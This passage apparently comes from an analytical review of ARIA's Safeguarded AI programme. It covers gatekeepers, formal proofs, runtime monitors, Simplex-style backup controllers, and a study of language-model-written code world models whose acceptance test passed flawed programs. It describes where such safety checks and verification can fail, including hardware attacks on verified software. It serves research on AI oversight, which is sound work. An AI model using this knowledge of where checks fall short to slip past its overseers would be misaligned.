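Dalrymple later directed a programme on these ideas at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper" that would check AI systems before and during deployment. Teams of people would audit the world models. The first applications had to be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly understood the system and could measure it in enough detail. They also had to be "predictable in principle", meaning that tiny differences in the starting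 state would not make the predictions unreliable. Balancing an electricity grid was one candidate. These conditions exclude many of the cases that critics consider hopeless, including some of the dangers that motivated the research.

ARIA changed the plan in November 2025, and *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to the speed of progress in frontier AI. In the May 2026 edition of *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as programme director, writes that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building tools for formal modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

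The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity, with physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices to follow as the tools improve. Its first results will therefore provide little evidence about transfer to physical machines. ARIA's reason for the change was not that models of physical systems had failed, so the change is not evidence against them.

Software is a sensible place to start because people designed the rules that programs follow. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But programs run on physical hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting that hardware's physical properties.

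Ammann describes the planned guarantees as "relative to a formal model" and wants people to focus their checking on specifications and assumptions. Software would also check during operation whether new observations are consistent with the model. For some physical systems, the programme would certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together, as in the Simplex architecture.

Someone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it applies to the actual system, a problem Ammann leaves open. For scientific models in fields such as climate and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is a weaker goal, since a consistent climate model can still predict the wrong temperature.

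### World models written as code

AI systems can help write world models only if they can turn a description of the rules into a correct program. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, 2026) tested this on three small simulated worlds, including a software project and a hospital-style queue. A language model wrote a program that calculated each next state from the current state and an action. The researchers accepted the program if it ran properly and kept stated conditions true in a set of test cases.

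The accepted programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps without an error. A language model that predicted each next state directly got none of the 24 runs right. Schwoebel and colleagues explain the difference with a formula like the one for world models. A predictor with error rate ε per step gets all t steps right with probability about (1 − ε)^t. A correct program does not accumulate errors because it applies the same rules exactly at every step.

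However, their ε measures errors relative to a simulated world whose rules the researchers wrote, whereas a safety guarantee requires an ε measured against the real world. Writing the model as code does not reduce real-world errors if its rules are wrong. For example, a program that assumes a braking rate of 8 m/s² will make exactly the same mistake at every step on ice. Schwoebel and colleagues accept that their method moves the gap between model and reality to the specification and to perception, the step that turns observations into the program's variables.

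The acceptance test can also miss errors in translating the rules. When a language model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, the test accepted all of them, but none handled every case correctly. In the car example, a condition that the speed must never rise during braking is true for both b = 8 and b = 3, so a program with either value would pass.
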